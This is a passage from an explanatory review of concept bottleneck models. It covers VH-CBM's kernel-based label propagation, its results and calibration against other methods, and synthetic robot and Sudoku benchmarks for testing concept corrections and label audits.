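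$$K(z_a, z_b) = \alpha^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_a - z_b \rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

The method learns $\alpha$ and the length $\rho$ from the data. At a distance of $\rho$, the influence is 61% of its maximum. At three times that distance it is about 1%, so the prediction returns to a default value with high uncertainty. For concepts that exclude one another, such as colours of the same object, VH-CBM predicts all the options together, so strong evidence for red also counts against blue. Finally, it trains a linear layer on every image to predict the answer from the concept scores.

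The experiments began with 40 labelled images and added 60 in each of five rounds, to reach 340. That is 0.7% of the training images in Shapes3D and 1.4% in CelebA, but 7% in CUB and almost 5% in Derma, a collection of skin lesions. The table gives concept F1 scores, averaged over concepts:

| Dataset | Best VLM-CBM | Standard model, same number of labelled images | VH-CBM with CLIP | VH-CBM with DINO | Standard model, all labels |
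|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Derma | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The result for Shapes3D is the most impressive, because its reference labels are exact and CLIP's labels were very poor. CLIP evidently represents the colours and shapes well enough but matches them badly with words, and a few hundred labelled pictures correct the matching.

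On CUB, VH-CBM did better with 7% of the labels than the standard model did with all of them, but it also had a stronger image network. The voted labels also make the task easier, because if the network places birds of one species close together, a single labelled photograph can supply most of the labels for the rest.

A plain linear classifier fitted to the same representations is a strong baseline. VH-CBM outperformed it and the other methods in six of the eight combinations of dataset and network. On CelebA and Derma with DINO, the linear classifier did about as well or slightly better.

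The paper also helps clarify Debole and colleagues' puzzling AUC values, most of which were below 0.5. It reports new values for LaBo, label-free CBM and VLG-CBM on the same three datasets, and eight of the nine are between 0.62 and 0.91. The concepts in these models are therefore mostly poor, but better than chance.

VH-CBM's scores were well calibrated, with calibration errors of 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for the standard models with full labels and up to 0.89 for LaBo. Part of this gap may arise because the comparison treats all scores as probabilities. LaBo's scores are similarities and were not designed to be read that way. The fully labelled model for Shapes3D predicted nearly every concept correctly but still had an error of 0.38, so its scores must have been either far too cautious or not meant as probabilities.

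Good calibration helps to decide what to label next. Labelling 340 CUB photographs completely would take about 38,000 judgements, more than three times as many as the audit described above. VH-CBM reduces this work by having an expert label the concepts whose predictions are least certain. It selects only the concepts, not the images. Its concept predictions improved faster with this rule than with random choices.

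This form of uncertainty mostly reflects how far an image is from the labelled ones. If an expert mislabels an image, the method will spread the error to similar images with high confidence, and with only 340 examples a single error can affect many predictions. It would be worth having two people label this small set.

### Testing repairs where the truth is known

All of these methods are hard to test on real datasets, because nobody knows for certain which labels are wrong. *Measuring What Matters* surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used CUB. It lists noisy labels as a problem in six of the ten most popular datasets. Its own benchmarks use computer-generated data, so the researchers know the true concepts and the rule that connects them to the answer.

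One benchmark consists of cartoon robots of two types, which differ in features such as the shape of the head and feet. An ordinary network classified 88% of them correctly. The researchers trained bottleneck models on different concept labels and then corrected every concept:

| Concepts and labels | Accuracy without corrections | Accuracy with all concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts in the true rule, correctly labelled | 84.5% | 92.0% |
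| The concepts an annotator would notice, correctly labelled | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same concepts, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |

With CLIP's labels, perfect corrections made the model barely better than guessing. To find out why, the researchers replaced each concept score with the model's own yes-or-no answer. This left the model's judgment of which concepts were present unchanged, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The model must have depended on leaked information in the exact scores, which any correction erases. Analysts can run this test on their own models without reference labels. The researchers saw the same loss of accuracy after corrections on two real datasets.

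The second row shows an error that no audit of labels would find. The annotators' list has six types of foot because the training pictures contain only six, but the test pictures contain ten. For a robot with an unfamiliar foot, all six labels are correctly "absent", so they give the model no information about whether the foot is pointed or flat. Even with every concept corrected, the model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

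Another experiment shows why an audit should report each concept separately. A simulated expert and a language model both corrected the robots' concepts, and each was right about 80% of the time. The expert's corrections produced 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have, but the language model's produced only 11%. The expert was equally reliable on every concept, whereas the language model did no better than chance at telling whether a robot had knees, the concept with which the bottleneck model most often needed help. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers about knees, the results reversed.

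A second benchmark, based on Sudoku boards, shows how accurate concepts may need to be. A board is valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are valid. When the researchers lowered the resolution of the pictures, each concept detector became only a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. If the mistakes are independent, error rates of about 1% and 2.5% per concept would produce these shares. An audit with a margin of error of 10 percentage points couldn't tell such rates apart. Estimating an error rate of 2% to within one point takes about 750 checks per concept.

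These benchmarks could also test repair methods. A researcher could plant wrong labels in the robot data and count how many each method finds. Randomly flipped labels would be the easy case. A harder test would be to mark every blue robot as having knees, then check whether a method detects the wrong labels or learns to associate blue with knees.
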